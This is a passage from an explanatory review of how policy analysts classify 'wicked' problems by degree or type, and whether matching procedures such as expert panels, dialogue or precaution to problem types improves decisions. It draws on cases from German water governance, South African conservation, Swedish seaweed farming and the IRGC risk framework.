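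The survey is therefore evidence against a class that requires every property, but much weaker evidence against one that requires most of them. However, nobody has said how many properties count as "most", and a class without a membership rule is hard to test. Peters and Tarpey conclude that the concept does not seem useful for strict sorting, although the presence or absence of particular attributes can still help people understand a problem. This is closer to the view that problems differ by degree than to the view that they fall into distinct types.

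### Degrees of what?

Alford and Head (2017) argue in *Wicked and less wicked problems* that problems are wicked to different degrees and in different ways. According to ANZSOG's summary, they object to treating wicked problems as a single class because people who see all wicked problems as equally wicked respond to them all in the same way, and so have little chance of dealing well with any particular one.

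Their typology has two dimensions, each with three grades. One is the problem itself, where both the problem and its solution may be clear, only the problem may be clear, or neither may be. The other is the people involved, who may cooperate, may each hold only part of the relevant knowledge, or may have conflicting values and interests. This gives nine cells, with tame problems in one corner and very wicked ones in the opposite corner. The middle grade for people is useful because people who don't disagree may still be unable to see a problem until they talk. For example, hospital staff may know why patients return after treatment, while housing officials know which of those patients live in damp flats.

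The best reason to prefer degrees to types is that the properties themselves vary by degree. A freeway is harder to undo than a tax change, and a leak from a nuclear waste store may be impossible to undo. Degrees also allow a more sensible standard of success. Alford and Head think that "solving" wicked problems is an impossible and perhaps unnecessary standard, and that governments should aim to make progress or manage the problem better. A city that reduces the number of people sleeping rough from 2,000 to 1,500 has made progress, even though it has not solved homelessness.

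It is difficult to rank problems by how wicked they are because wickedness has several components. A nuclear waste store that everyone in a country supports is far harder to reverse than a school's starting time, but the starting time may be far more contested. To say which problem is more wicked, an analyst would have to weigh irreversibility against disagreement, and no one has proposed relative weights for them.

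In *Position*, a paper on designing AI for environmental problems, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) argues that treating wickedness as a yes-or-no category is of little practical use to researchers, and offers a diagnostic for grading how wicked a problem is. The first part turns Rittel and Webber's ten properties into a checklist. The more of these properties a problem has, the more a researcher should depart from standard methods.

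The second part uses Hisschemöller and Hoppe's two axes and gives a worked example for each cell. Turning a wind farm's turbines to produce the most energy is a structured problem, because engineers understand the physics, agree on the aim and can turn the turbines back. With cameras that help rangers catch poachers, the disagreement is about values, because the cameras work as intended but also record local people. With predicting how a coral reef will respond to restoration, the difficulty is a lack of knowledge, although most people want the reef to recover. AI-driven precision agriculture is fully wicked in her scheme, because little is known about what it will do to soils and farm ownership over decades, and agribusiness, smallholders and ecologists want different things from it.

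The examples are well chosen, but the grading is rough. Pérez-Ortiz weights every property on the checklist equally and does not say how many count as a lot, who should fill it in, or what to do when the checklist and the two axes give different results. For example, a dam that everyone supports might have five or six of the properties but still count as structured on the two axes. She also sets out to replace a binary with a spectrum but ends up with four categories.

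She suggests that wickedness grows as a problem becomes more tightly coupled to other systems, because each link brings new unknowns and new people with something at stake. If that is right, the two axes are not independent. Coupling would move problems from the structured cell towards the unstructured one, and few would fall in the other two. This could be why a simple contrast between tame and wicked problems seems right to so many people.

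Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco grade problems on other dimensions, system complexity and stakeholder divergence, in a review summarised in ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026). System complexity means many connected parts that affect one another. Stakeholder divergence covers differences in values, knowledge and power, so it rises both when two scientists read the same data differently and when two citizens want different things. Hisschemöller and Hoppe would put those disputes on separate axes. A problem could easily change type if an analyst moved it from one scheme to the other.

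ANZSOG illustrates each of its four types with an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Delivering food to vulnerable people during a lockdown was tame, while allocating a hospital's resources needed analysis. Remote-work policy divided people even though the system was manageable. Public health strategies for the pandemic's effects on mental health needed analysis and also divided people. As in the earlier examples about roads, the types apply to particular questions rather than to the pandemic as a whole.

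### Do the degrees bunch together?

Problems can vary by degree and still fall into distinct types. Weight is a matter of degree, but the weights of all the mice and elephants in a zoo would form two groups with nothing in between. Finding out whether policy problems cluster like this requires rating many of them.

In *Clusters of water governance problems and their effects on policy delivery*, Kirschke, Franke and colleagues (2019) used interviews to measure the wickedness of 37 water-related problems in Germany, then compared it with official data on what governments had delivered. In *Mapping Complexity in Environmental Governance*, a companion study of 37 German water problems, Kirschke, Borchardt and Newig describe 65 semi-standardised expert interviews that produced 158 assessments. That is about four assessments per problem, so if one interviewee gave a 10 where another would have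 given a 2, the problem's average would move by about two points.

The companion study rated five dimensions: goals, variables, dynamics, interconnectedness and uncertainty about information. The 2019 study used three factors: goals, uncertainty and system complexity. System complexity presumably combines variables, dynamics and interconnectedness. A cluster analysis, which groups cases with similar scores, then produced four clusters. One was tame, one was wicked, one stood out for uncertainty and one for system complexity. Kirschke's dissertation reports the same four.

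This is the best evidence that types exist, and it counts against a simple split between tame and wicked problems, because two of the four clusters are neither. But the clusters do not match Hisschemöller and Hoppe's four cells. None is named for disputed goals, so none clearly corresponds to problems like abortion law. Such problems may be rare in water management, and the measure may also miss them. Its dimensions come from psychological research on complex problem solving, where one person can have conflicting goals, so a high score for "goals" does not necessarily mean that people disagree with one another.

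Cluster analysis can also find groups where there are no gaps, which is a well-known weakness. Suppose twelve problems score 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 11 on one scale. A program set to make four groups will put 0 to 2 together, then 3 to 5, 6 to 8 and 9 to 11, even though the scores are evenly spaced. Clusters are more convincing when wide gaps separate them or when they appear again in a new set of problems. With 37 problems, each cluster has only about nine members on average, and all the problems come from one policy field in one country.

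The companion study found that the problems tended towards medium degrees of complexity. This would favour the degree view if most problems were medium in each respect, since they would then lie where a boundary between types has to run. But an average can't show this, because a problem that scores 9 for uncertainty and 1 for system complexity averages 5, the same as a problem that scores 5 for each. Both findings could be true if many of the problems were difficult in one respect and easy in another.

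Kirschke and colleagues also asked whether the clusters differed in policy delivery, meaning how far officials had formulated goals and put measures into effect. They found statistically significant effects on goal formulation and on the number of measures "in construction". Statistical significance means that differences this large would be unlikely if the clusters were really alike, but it doesn't measure how much the differences matter in practice. *Water-related problématiques*, a later analysis of water problems, describes the 2019 result as clear associations between complexity and delivery. That description is generous, because it rests on two effects from a study that looked at several dimensions of delivery.

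The second effect is also hard to interpret, because a large number of measures in construction could mean either that officials started quickly or that they were slow to finish. Still, the clusters are related to official records from a different source, which would be unlikely if they were only an artifact of the software. This gives some reason to think the grouping reflects a real difference among these problems, though a simple difficulty score might have predicted delivery equally well.

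### A judgment that can change

Turnbull and Hoppe reject the concept of wicked problems in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*. They propose looking instead at the degree of problematicity and the degree of political distance between the actors. Problematicity is high when the available answers are weak and people keep returning to the question. Their proposal resembles the degree view, but they see problems as judgments people make about situations, and in policymaking as political judgments, rather than as things or properties of states of the world.

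The argument follows from Hoppe's definition of a problem as a gap between "is" and "ought", which makes a problem's structure depend on the facts and standards that people accept. Hoppe and Turnbull say the same set of problems may look unstructured now and structured later, and that a problem keeps its structure only as long as a dominant group of people working on the policy defines it that way. An unexpected event or a shift in power can reopen the debate over how to define it. They even say that any problem may become wicked if people question it thoroughly enough.

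Their remarks on the #MeToo movement suggest how a problem might move in the other direction. They say an analyst's task is to turn the movement's anger into programmes that measurably reduce sexual harassment, rather than to express that anger. The problem becomes more structured once an employer has a definition of harassment, a complaints procedure and a yearly count. It loses some of that structure if employees then object that the count leaves out everyone who was afraid to complain.

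In *Troubling wicked problems*, Bacchi (2018) similarly criticizes well-meaning researchers who call issues "wicked" to draw attention to their many causes. She argues that they still treat "obesity" or "climate change" as given, which makes it harder to understand the governing practices that helped to produce the problem in that form. For example, a health ministry that names obesity as the problem has already chosen to look at people's weight rather than at what shops sell near schools, and calling the problem wicked leaves that choice unexamined.

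Hoppe and Turnbull conclude too much from the fact that somebody has to judge a situation before it counts as a problem. If a town stops regarding its dam as a problem, the dam will still be just as hard to remove. Their claim that questioning makes a problem wicked also applies only if there are no plausible procedures for answering the questions and no legitimate political procedures for bringing people closer together. Someone who questions how a city repairs potholes soon gets good answers, because engineers have tested the materials. Whether such answers are available depends on how asphalt behaves as well as on who is in power.

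Judgments are also facts about the people who make them, so others can be wrong about them. An estate agent can misjudge the price of a house, even though the price depends entirely on what people are willing to pay. Similarly, an official can misjudge how far residents accept her figures. The waste agency could therefore be wrong about the type of its problem even if the type consisted only of people's judgments. On this reading, the four cells still describe opinion at a particular time, and it makes sense to measure that opinion and measure it again later.

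### Ten conservation issues in South Africa

In *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, Seymour, Tolley and colleagues (2026) tried to place issues on the two axes numerically. Fourteen biodiversity professionals looked for issues likely to matter over the next five to ten years. They narrowed 51 candidates to ten over three rounds, with anonymous scoring and a seven-hour online meeting. Each participant then rated every issue for social consensus and for scientific knowledge. The scale is reversed, so 10 means little or no consensus, or little or no scientific certainty.

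Only one issue, utility poles and power lines, came out as "simple". Scientists understand the harm they do quite well. For example, the poles give pied crows nesting sites in treeless areas, and the crows then prey on other species. Most sectors also agree that the country needs the poles. The other nine issues were "complex", meaning that knowledge is incomplete and people disagree. One of these, pesticides, overlapped with the "socially complicated" zone because their effects are relatively well known, but farmers, conservationists and health officials disagree about how much to use.

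Participants were told to give high scores to issues that were unfamiliar or about to intensify and low scores to familiar ones, so the selection favoured issues that scientists had not yet had time to study. The finding that nine in ten were complex therefore cannot be generalised to all conservation problems. A scan of routine conservation work, such as repairing fences, would probably fill other cells.

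How raters classify utility poles also depends on which question they have in mind when they judge consensus. People agree that South Africa needs electricity lines, but they may agree much less about whether a company should pay to keep crows off them, or about the official corridors where new lines can avoid a full environmental assessment. A rater thinking about the need for power will report a consensus that one thinking about the corridors may not see.

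### Same mean, opposite agreement

Seymour and colleagues plotted each issue as an ellipse centred on the mean vote, with a width and height that reflect the standard errors. A standard error estimates the precision of the group's mean and shrinks as the group grows, so it doesn't measure how far the raters disagreed. The individual votes would show that, but Seymour and colleagues didn't publish them.

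Suppose seven of the fourteen raters gave an issue a 2 and the other seven gave it an 8. The mean would be 5, and the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a vote from the mean, would be 3.1. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of fourteen gives a standard error of 0.8. A range of one standard error either side of the mean would run from 4.2 to 5.8 and contain none of the votes.

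The mean has a similar fault, as the example of the two panels of engineers showed for estimates of probability. Ratings of consensus are also ambiguous, because "rate this from 0 to 10" could mean giving one's own view or estimating how far other people agree. For example, ten people might rate a proposed pesticide ban on a scale where 10 is high.

| Votes | Mean | Standard deviation | If they rate their own support for the ban | If they rate how far society agrees |
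|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people score 5 | 5 | 0 | They all support it half-heartedly | They agree that society is partly agreed |
| Five score 0, five score 10 | 5 | 5.3 | They form two opposed camps | They disagree about whether society agrees |

Plotting only the mean puts both groups at the same point. If the ten are rating their own support, though, the first group should be at the top of the value axis and the second at the bottom.

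The South African participants were estimating consensus in society. A wide spread in their votes might mean that they knew different parts of society, so it would not show that society is divided. A conservation lawyer who spends her days in court and an ecologist who works with cooperative landowners could give very different scores, and both could be right about the people they meet. To find out how far farmers and health officials agree, researchers would have to ask them.

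### Where the line falls

Even with perfectly accurate scores, a problem's cell can depend on a small difference in where the analyst sets the cut-off between low and high. Suppose a problem scores 4.6 for knowledge and 5.2 for agreement on values, again with 10 as high, and the analyst uses the same cut-off on both axes. With a cut-off of 4.5, the problem is high on both, but with a cut-off of 5, it is low on knowledge and high on agreement.

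| Cut-off | Knowledge (4.6) | Values (5.2) | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Settled | Agreed | Structured |
| 5.0 | Uncertain | Agreed | Moderately structured, means disputed |
| 5.5 | Uncertain | Contested | Unstructured |

Shifting the cut-off by a single point moves the problem through three of the four cells, although nobody has changed their mind. Under Hisschemöller and Hoppe's strategies, the government would switch from ruling to negotiating to learning.

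A problem that scores 9 on both axes would stay structured under all three cut-offs. The choice of cut-off matters most for problems near the middle, and there could be many of these if the German water problems are typical. According to Seymour and colleagues, a socially complicated issue requires talks with stakeholders but no more research, whereas a complex one also requires scientific work. Moving the boundary slightly could therefore affect whether anyone pays for another study of pesticides in South Africa. An analyst could avoid much of this trouble by reporting the scores with their spread and treating a problem near a boundary as a candidate for both cells.

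### Whose votes count?

Seymour and colleagues acknowledge that the makeup of their group probably influenced the ratings. Of the fourteen participants, eleven had academic affiliations and seven worked for government biodiversity research institutions, with some doing both. They suggest that future scans could include agriculture, industry, and people with indigenous and local knowledge. Farmers, who are one side of the disagreement over pesticides, therefore had no representative among the people who rated that issue.

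Suppose fourteen conservationists all rate their support for a pesticide ban at 9, and fourteen farmers all rate theirs at 1. Because the members of each group agree completely, either group's ratings alone would place the problem among those with agreed values. Combining the groups gives a mean of 5, with no agreement between them, and only these combined ratings would show the conflict.

When the groups are combined, the result depends on how many people are invited from each. With fourteen conservationists and two farmers, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation falls from about 4 to under 3, so the problem looks less contested. But the two farmers are as opposed as before, and if they represent 30,000 others, the conflict is just as large. Inviting more people doesn't help much unless someone has decided which groups to include and in what proportions.

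There is a reasonable case for counting different people on the knowledge and values axes. Toxicologists know more than most citizens about what a pesticide does to insects, but they have no special authority on how to weigh the insects against a farmer's harvest. Even this division has exceptions, as the Lyme disease case showed. Scoring each group separately would at least show a minister that the conservationists agree among themselves and so do the farmers, which a single average hides. She would still have to decide which groups to include, and anyone left out would have good reason to dispute the type she assigns.

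## Does matching the procedure to the problem improve decisions?

After a minister has decided whose views to count, placing her problem in a cell of the typology helps her only if the procedure recommended for that cell works better there than the alternatives would. Researchers could in principle test whether it does.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test needs many comparable problems of each type, some handled by the recommended procedure and some by another. For example, researchers could randomly assign forty structured and forty unstructured local disputes to either a panel of experts or a broad dialogue, then count the decisions still in force five years later.

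| Type of dispute | Experts alone | Broad dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Unstructured | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

These results would support the matching claim, because each procedure does better on its own type of problem. If the dialogues had also succeeded in 19 of the 20 structured disputes, the results would support using dialogues for both types of problem. A study that covers only unstructured problems therefore can't test the claim, even if every dialogue in it succeeds.

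Governments rarely choose procedures at random. They often consult widely because a dispute is already bitter, so consultation can look harmful when the bitterness came first. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing disputes that were equally bitter at the start. They also have to record each problem's type before the outcome is known. Otherwise they could explain every failed expert decision by saying that the problem must have been unstructured, and no result could count against the claim that matching improves decisions. The German water study linked problem types to policy delivery, but it didn't compare procedures.

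Even a modest claim about the effect of one procedure needs a comparison group. *Q Methodology to Support the Design and Evaluation of Stakeholder Dialogue* (Cuppen, 2013) discusses a citizens' jury that deliberated for four days about a disputed road through an Australian rainforest. The jurors' views changed significantly, but nobody measured the views of similar people who weren't on the jury, so outside events may have contributed to the change.

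### Success by whose standard?

In the hypothetical test, a decision succeeded if it was still in force after five years. A decision to build a dam in a bad location would easily meet that standard. The waste agency would consider opening its incinerator on time a success, but many residents would consider that a failure.

When people agree on values, researchers can judge a decision by how well it achieves the shared goal. For example, they can count road deaths because everyone wants fewer of them. When values conflict, people also disagree about what to measure. The claim that matching the procedure to the problem improves decisions is therefore hardest to test on unstructured problems, where officials most need advice.

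Researchers can try to avoid the difficulty by judging the process instead, for example by asking how far stakeholders were involved. Cuppen (2012), in *A quasi-experimental evaluation of learning in a stakeholder dialogue on bio-energy*, says most evaluations do this and assume that a good process makes learning likely. Cuppen sets a higher standard, under which evaluators should define the learning they expect in measurable terms, include a comparison group, and use a repeatable method that suits the problem. Opponents in a dispute could probably all accept learning as a measure, but a group can understand every view and still make a bad decision.

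Using several measures is more informative, though it will seldom show that one approach is best. Daviter (2017), in *Coping, taming or solving*, mentions a list of four criteria for governing wicked problems and thinks that even so short a list would almost guarantee mixed results for every approach. Mixed results can still be useful. The agency and the residents might agree beforehand to record how long the decision took, how many leaks followed, and whether officials answered the objection about skipped inspections. Each side could then weigh the results as it liked.

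### Authority, competition and collaboration

The table in the invented test has two procedures, but writers on wicked problems have proposed more. Nancy Roberts, an American scholar of public management, described three strategies in *Wicked Problems and Network Approaches to Resolution* (2000).

An authoritative strategy gives a few people the power to define the problem and decide what to do about it. Daviter quotes her list of reasons for choosing them, which includes expertise, rank, information and "coercive power". This saves time, but the few may be wrong, and possibly none of them will have a motive to point it out.

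In a competitive strategy, rival groups fight for the power to impose their own definition of the problem. Competition gives outsiders a chance to overturn a bad definition, but it can also use up everyone's resources and end in stalemate. In a collaborative strategy, the groups work out a definition together. They may find one they can all accept, but the meetings take time and any participant may be able to delay the result.

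For Roberts, the choice of procedure depends mainly on who holds power and whether others contest it. Two towns could have the same disagreement about an incinerator, but only one might have a mayor strong enough to settle it. Typologies based on agreement would put both disputes in the same cell.

### Coping, taming and solving

Daviter distinguishes three aims a government can have when it deals with a wicked problem: solving it, taming it or coping with it. A city with rising drug deaths illustrates the difference.

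The city tames the problem by giving an existing department a part it can handle. If the police get it, they can start next week with their own budget and measure success by the number of arrests, as they already do. Daviter thinks taming is the most common approach and the easiest to manage. But officials then stop asking what the problem is, which was Rittel and Webber's objection to taming too early. Arrests can rise while the deaths continue, and prison may make some users' lives worse.

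To solve the problem, the city tries to deal with all of it at once. Daviter includes two popular reforms in this approach. Collaborative governance brings outside groups into the decision, and joined-up government has departments work to a common plan under stronger central control. He points out that the two can conflict, because every additional participant makes central coordination harder.

Central control also has a drawback, since the people at the top can attend to only a few things. After the attacks of 2001, the United States put much of its crisis work under the new Department of Homeland Security. Studies that Daviter cites found that the focus on terrorism drew staff and analysis away from other work and left the country less prepared.

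To cope, the city lets a clinic, the police and the housing office each try a partial remedy, even if the remedies overlap or partly contradict. They can try to reduce deaths without agreeing on what a good drug policy is. The idea comes from Lindblom's work on small steps. The main test of coping is how quickly people notice and correct their mistakes, and it works badly if mistakes are hard to see or impossible to undo.

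Daviter concludes that none of these approaches is best for wicked problems in general. He would choose among them by asking questions such as whether a problem can be divided and whether mistakes can be reversed. The knowledge and value axes don't cover such questions, as the drinking-water example showed for reversibility.

Other scholars match procedures to problems differently. Daviter thinks coping could suit drug abuse, forced migration and food safety. Daniel Metlay and Daniel Sarewitz, whom he cites, think it suits only well-structured problems, because in a wicked problem officials may never be able to tell that a policy has gone wrong. Daviter argues from the literature and doesn't test either view, so his article can't settle the disagreement.

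### How much participation does each type need?

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a ladder, with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. Her names for the rungs imply that higher is always better. Margot Hurlbert and Joyeeta Gupta disagreed, and in 2015 they proposed a "split ladder", on which the right rung depends on which of Hisschemöller and Hoppe's four types the problem belongs to. They applied it to four cases in Argentina, Chile and two Canadian provinces.

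Potting, Thomas and Gröndahl (2021) explain in *Stakeholder participation in sustainability assessment of non-wicked problems* that a structured problem needs little or no participation, because people already trust how officials handle it. The other three types need a good deal of participation to build or keep trust.

Potting and colleagues accept this for problems with disputed values but not for those where only the means are in doubt. For the second type, they recommend intensive discussion while people define the problem, so that the research covers their concerns. After that, researchers can mostly just keep people informed, since too many meetings would tire everyone out, as long as they check now and then that no conflict over values has developed. Hisschemöller and Hoppe recommended negotiation for the same type of problem, so an official who has identified the type correctly still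 faces conflicting advice.

A later literature review with the same main title, *The split ladder of participation*, counts 162 papers that cite the framework. These citations show that researchers find the idea useful, but not that following it leads to better decisions. The review also reports that governments rely too much on methods that limit participation. It describes low trust as an opportunity because it can give people a reason to take part.

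### Seaweed farming in Sweden

Potting and colleagues tried their own version of the rule in Seafarm, a project in which five Swedish universities studied how to farm and process seaweed. The research council that funded it required them to involve stakeholders but didn't say when or how. Nearly everyone they had spoken to liked the idea of seaweed farming, but little was known about its costs or its effects on the sea. They therefore classed the problem as having agreed goals and uncertain means, with a small risk of conflict over values, for example with people who sail along the coast.

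In April 2014 they held a workshop to define the problem. Seventeen of the fifty people they invited came: ten researchers, four people from companies and three from government. In small groups, they listed present and future problems, described an industry they would like to see, and suggested how to achieve it. The participants' concerns shaped the later studies, which covered greenhouse gas emissions, the space available along the coast, the economics of the industry and public opinion.

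The opinion survey also served as a check on the classification. Participants had warned that residents might object to the look of the farms, so the researchers surveyed people on the west coast in 2015 and got 695 usable answers. Respondents mostly favoured the scenarios for future farming, although a majority answered most of the general questions neutrally, apparently because they knew little about the subject. Few accounts of matching include such a check, but it was sensible because the team could have changed its procedure if the survey had found strong opposition.

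The case shows that an early workshop can change what researchers study. It provides much less evidence about whether the team chose the right amount of participation. The researchers classified the problem themselves, and they mainly invited people with a professional or financial interest in the project. All six invitees from outside business, research and government said they couldn't attend. Residents and leisure groups had no direct part in the workshop, though they are the people most likely to object to a farm off their beach.

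The main test of the consensus will come when companies apply to build large farms. Potting and colleagues accept that it may not last, and that the problem could become unstructured as the industry grows. They planned to present the results to stakeholders at a conference in June 2020 but had to postpone it because of the pandemic. No other seaweed project used a different procedure for comparison.

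### Choosing participants by their views

Cuppen's study of a dialogue about energy from biomass (crops, wood and organic waste) has a comparison group. The dialogue took place in the Netherlands in 2007 and 2008. The problem was unstructured because people disagreed about both the goals of using biomass and its effects on carbon dioxide emissions and land use.

Organisers of stakeholder meetings usually invite people from industry, universities, environmental groups and so on. This brings in different views only if people in different kinds of organisation think differently, which was not true for biomass. Cuppen and her colleagues therefore identified the views first and then looked for participants who held them.

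The researchers used Q methodology, a technique for finding groups of people who see an issue in a similar way. They collected about 200 statements on biomass from debates, reports and newspapers and reduced them to sixty. Seventy-five people then ranked the sixty statements by how close each was to their own opinion, and a statistical analysis grouped similar rankings into six perspectives. People with the "Hit the brakes" perspective wanted a halt until somebody could guarantee that biomass was sustainable. Those with the "Just do it, step by step" perspective thought that nobody could yet know the best option and that people should act on what they knew.

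The organisers invited forty of the seventy-five, balancing the six perspectives. Common and rare views got similar numbers of places, although fourteen people clearly belonged to "Hit the brakes" alone and only three clearly belonged to a perspective that favoured small local firms. This makes sense if the aim is to learn, because people learn more from an argument they haven't heard before. But because the number of places doesn't reflect how many people hold a view, a government that uses this method should treat the result as a list of arguments rather than a measure of public opinion.

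After three workshops, eleven participants sorted the statements again, as did a comparison group of twelve people who had not attended. Each person in the comparison group had originally sorted the statements much like one of the regular participants. Cuppen measured how closely each person's new sorting resembled each of the six perspectives. On average, the resemblance increased among the participants and decreased in the comparison group, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. She concludes that the participants had come to understand the range of views better.

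Another possible explanation is that participants started to think in the organisers' categories, because the organisers had given them a report on the six perspectives and used the perspectives to form working groups. Cuppen says that the method was an intervention as well as a measurement. Participants said that the perspectives helped them understand the issue, which supports her reading. But the groups were small, people were not randomly assigned to them, and the views were no longer balanced by the end. Five of the eleven participants had started out in "Hit the brakes", and none came from the perspective that was optimistic about certified biomass from a global market.

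Even if we accept Cuppen's conclusion, it concerns learning and not the quality of any decision. She also compared a dialogue only with no dialogue. To test the matching claim, she would have needed to put some participants through a different procedure, such as a negotiation, and have similar groups work on a structured problem.

### Exploring first, deciding afterwards

New genomic techniques, which include gene editing, let plant breeders change a plant's genetic material more precisely than older methods allow. For years the European Union couldn't decide how to regulate them. An expert group that worked from 2007 to 2011 failed to agree on the status of all the techniques, and several more rounds of scientific advice followed. In 2021 the European Commission published a study based on a survey of governments and stakeholders. Opinions were split, and the Commission called for further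 work.

Poort, Swart and colleagues (2022), in *Restore politics in societal debates on new genomic techniques*, weren't surprised, because only two of the survey's 27 questions dealt with ethical concerns and the rest asked about people's use and experience of the techniques. The survey therefore couldn't reveal much about why some people want a different kind of farming altogether. Dijk and colleagues similarly point out that in sustainability assessments, an analyst can ask stakeholders a few multiple-choice questions and call this participation. A test of whether matching the procedure to the problem improves decisions would need to distinguish such a survey from a real dialogue.

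Poort and colleagues call the problem "doubly unstructured" because people disagree about the facts and values and also about how to handle that disagreement. An official who recommends a dialogue is then taking a side in the dispute over procedure, which complicates the claim that matching the procedure to the problem improves decisions.

Their proposal separates two tasks. In the first, a wide range of people explore the concerns and values behind the dispute, without trying to agree. Participants must be open about their values and interests and willing to change their minds. In return, they have a right to representation and may add their reservations to the majority's conclusions.

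Politicians and other participants, who may not have been in the first group, then define the policy problem and weigh the options. They have to acknowledge what the first group found, including the minority views. This resembles Hisschemöller and Hoppe's problem structuring, in which politicians also make the final choice. Poort and colleagues also say that authorities with a democratic mandate should approve both stages beforehand, which at least settles who chooses the procedure.

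The separation seems sensible, since people can speak more freely if they aren't bargaining over the wording of a law. But Poort and colleagues only propose it and report no trial of it. Technical consultation in the EU failed to end this dispute over many years, but that doesn't show that a two-stage procedure would have ended it.

The two cases of unstructured problems are hard to compare. The Dutch dialogue went fairly well and the European consultations didn't, but only the EU had to produce a rule that would bind all its member states, and many procedures look good when nothing has to be decided. The seaweed project, the biomass dialogue and the genomic-techniques proposal help an official design a consultation, but none of them tests whether a matched procedure works better than a mismatched one.

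### Can participation make things worse?

Sweden's reform of large carnivore management suggests that participation can do harm. Daviter summarises a study of the reform by Andreas Duit and Annette Löf, covering 2007 to 2011. The government decentralised decisions and gave stakeholders a larger role, hoping for more trust, a shared definition of the problem and better discussion. Duit and Löf found that the quality of the discussion got worse.

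Critics can also point to what the management scholar Chris Huxham calls "collaborative inertia", the tendency of joint work to be slow and achieve little. She and two colleagues concluded that governments should use collaboration sparingly, and the typology also reserves dialogue for the problems that need it. But Huxham and her colleagues expect collaboration to struggle most with complex issues that cross organisational boundaries, which are often the issues for which the typology recommends it.

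One reply is that dialogue can fail often and still be the best option for a problem. In the invented test, dialogue failed in eight of the twenty unstructured disputes, but the experts failed in fourteen. Critics therefore need to show that another approach does better on equally difficult problems. The Swedish study doesn't quite show this. The reform changed both who took part and where decisions were made, so it is hard to say which change caused the harm.

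Supporters also reply that bad design causes the trouble, which has some merit. The biomass participants knew they didn't have to agree, which may have kept the discussion friendly, whereas the Swedish reform aimed at a shared definition. But if supporters blame the design after every failure, no failure can count against participation. They should say beforehand what a good design is and accept the result if a dialogue that meets the description still goes badly.

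### Who gains from delay?

Calling a problem unstructured can also be a way to avoid a decision. In the earlier example of a limit on a chemical in drinking water, the stricter limit prevented four cancers a year and the filters cost €8 million a year. If the ministry first holds a two-year dialogue, eight more people get cancer and the water companies save €16 million. The companies therefore have a financial reason to say that the issue is complicated and that everyone deserves to be heard.

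Who benefits from delay depends on which rules apply in the meantime, so it isn't always companies. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with new gene-editing techniques fall under the rules for genetically modified organisms. Every further consultation left those strict rules in place, which suited opponents of the techniques better than firms that wanted to sell the seeds.

Treating a problem as purely technical can cause just as much delay. Wardekker, de Boer and colleagues (2009), in *Tool catalogue frame-based information tools*, match methods such as cost-benefit analysis and negotiation to Thompson and Tuden's four cells, but they warn that choosing a cell is itself a way of framing the problem. On climate change, for example, an official can ask how to reduce the uncertainty in the forecasts, or how best to manage a stretch of coast given that uncertainty. Wardekker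 and colleagues note that the first question can become an excuse for putting off action. In the European case, too, the Commission responded to deadlock by asking for more knowledge, and Poort and colleagues object that it is politicians' job to decide under uncertainty.

The best reply to the objection is that the ministry can hold the dialogue without delaying the limit. It could introduce the stricter limit now and let it lapse after two years unless parliament renews it. The water companies would then have no reason to prolong the discussion, although people who want the limit might. Somebody still has to choose the temporary rule, and that choice favours one side for two years. If the limit turns out to be unnecessary, the companies will have wasted €16 million on filters, but if the limit turns out to be right and the ministry has waited, the ministry can't undo the eight cancers.

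## How do the risk classes of the International Risk Governance Council compare?

The ministry that opened a dialogue about its drinking water still needed an interim rule, and none of the typologies based on agreement could help it choose one. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) did offer advice on this, sorting risks by what makes them hard to deal with and recommending caution for some and public debate for others.

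*The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025) is a history of the IRGC written partly by people who ran it. The IRGC began in 2003 as a foundation in Geneva, with money from the Swiss government, the reinsurance company Swiss Re and several electricity companies. It moved to EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, in 2012 and closed in 2023. The risk researcher Ortwin Renn led the work on its Risk Governance Framework, which the IRGC first described in a 2005 white paper, *Risk Governance: Towards an Integrative Approach*.

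### Four classes of risk

In a revised introduction to the framework, IRGC (2017) classifies risks as simple, complex, uncertain or ambiguous. With a simple risk, it is fairly clear what to do and few people object. The examples are car and plane accidents, for which governments require seat belts and flight recorders. A simple risk can still be large, since road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide.

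A risk is complex when experts find it hard to identify and quantify the causes of harm, as with a blackout in a large electricity grid. A grid with 200 substations has 19,900 pairs that could fail together and about 1.3 million groups of three. Engineers may have good data on every substation and still not know which combination of failures would cut off a city's power.

A risk is uncertain when the data are missing, unclear or poor. For example, a company might release a new organism before anyone has fully assessed what it could do. The L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 shows how officials can mishandle this kind of risk. Small tremors had shaken the Italian town for weeks when scientists met with the authorities and told them that the evidence was uncertain. The authorities urged residents to stay calm, saying the scientists had concluded that no major earthquake was impending, but one struck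 six days after the meeting.

In this classification, a risk is ambiguous when people hold differing but legitimate views of it. The 2005 white paper distinguishes two forms. In interpretative ambiguity, people accept the same result but disagree about what it means. For example, toxicologists might agree that an additive makes rats' livers 5% heavier but disagree about whether this is damage or a harmless adaptation. In normative ambiguity, people disagree about whether a risk is tolerable.

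| Class | Recommended strategy | Who takes part | Purpose of the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Routine: apply a law or standard | Regulators and industry experts | Use existing ways of assessing and reducing the risk |
| Complex | Act on the best scientific knowledge; make systems robust | Also outside scientists | Learn as much as possible about the risk and the options |
| Uncertain | Precaution; make systems resilient | Also the stakeholders affected | Decide together on a way forward |
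| Ambiguous | Discourse | Also civil society | Debate the risk and what lies behind it |

For the complex and uncertain classes, IRGC recommends one strategy for the source of the risk and another for whatever it might damage. If a riverside town's flood risk is complex, engineers can still calculate the likely floods, so the town can manage the water upstream and make itself robust by building a wall strong enough for the worst flood they calculate. If the risk is uncertain, nobody can calculate the likely floods. The town can then take precautions by avoiding decisions it couldn't reverse, such as building a hospital on the flood plain, and make itself resilient by preparing to recover from an unexpected flood, for instance by keeping boats and a second water supply.

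The IRGC's advice addresses reversibility, which the tables based on agreement do not. Under Hisschemöller and Hoppe's scheme, a government with agreed goals but doubtful means would negotiate. The IRGC would also advise it to take a first step small enough to undo, which is useful even if the negotiation goes badly.

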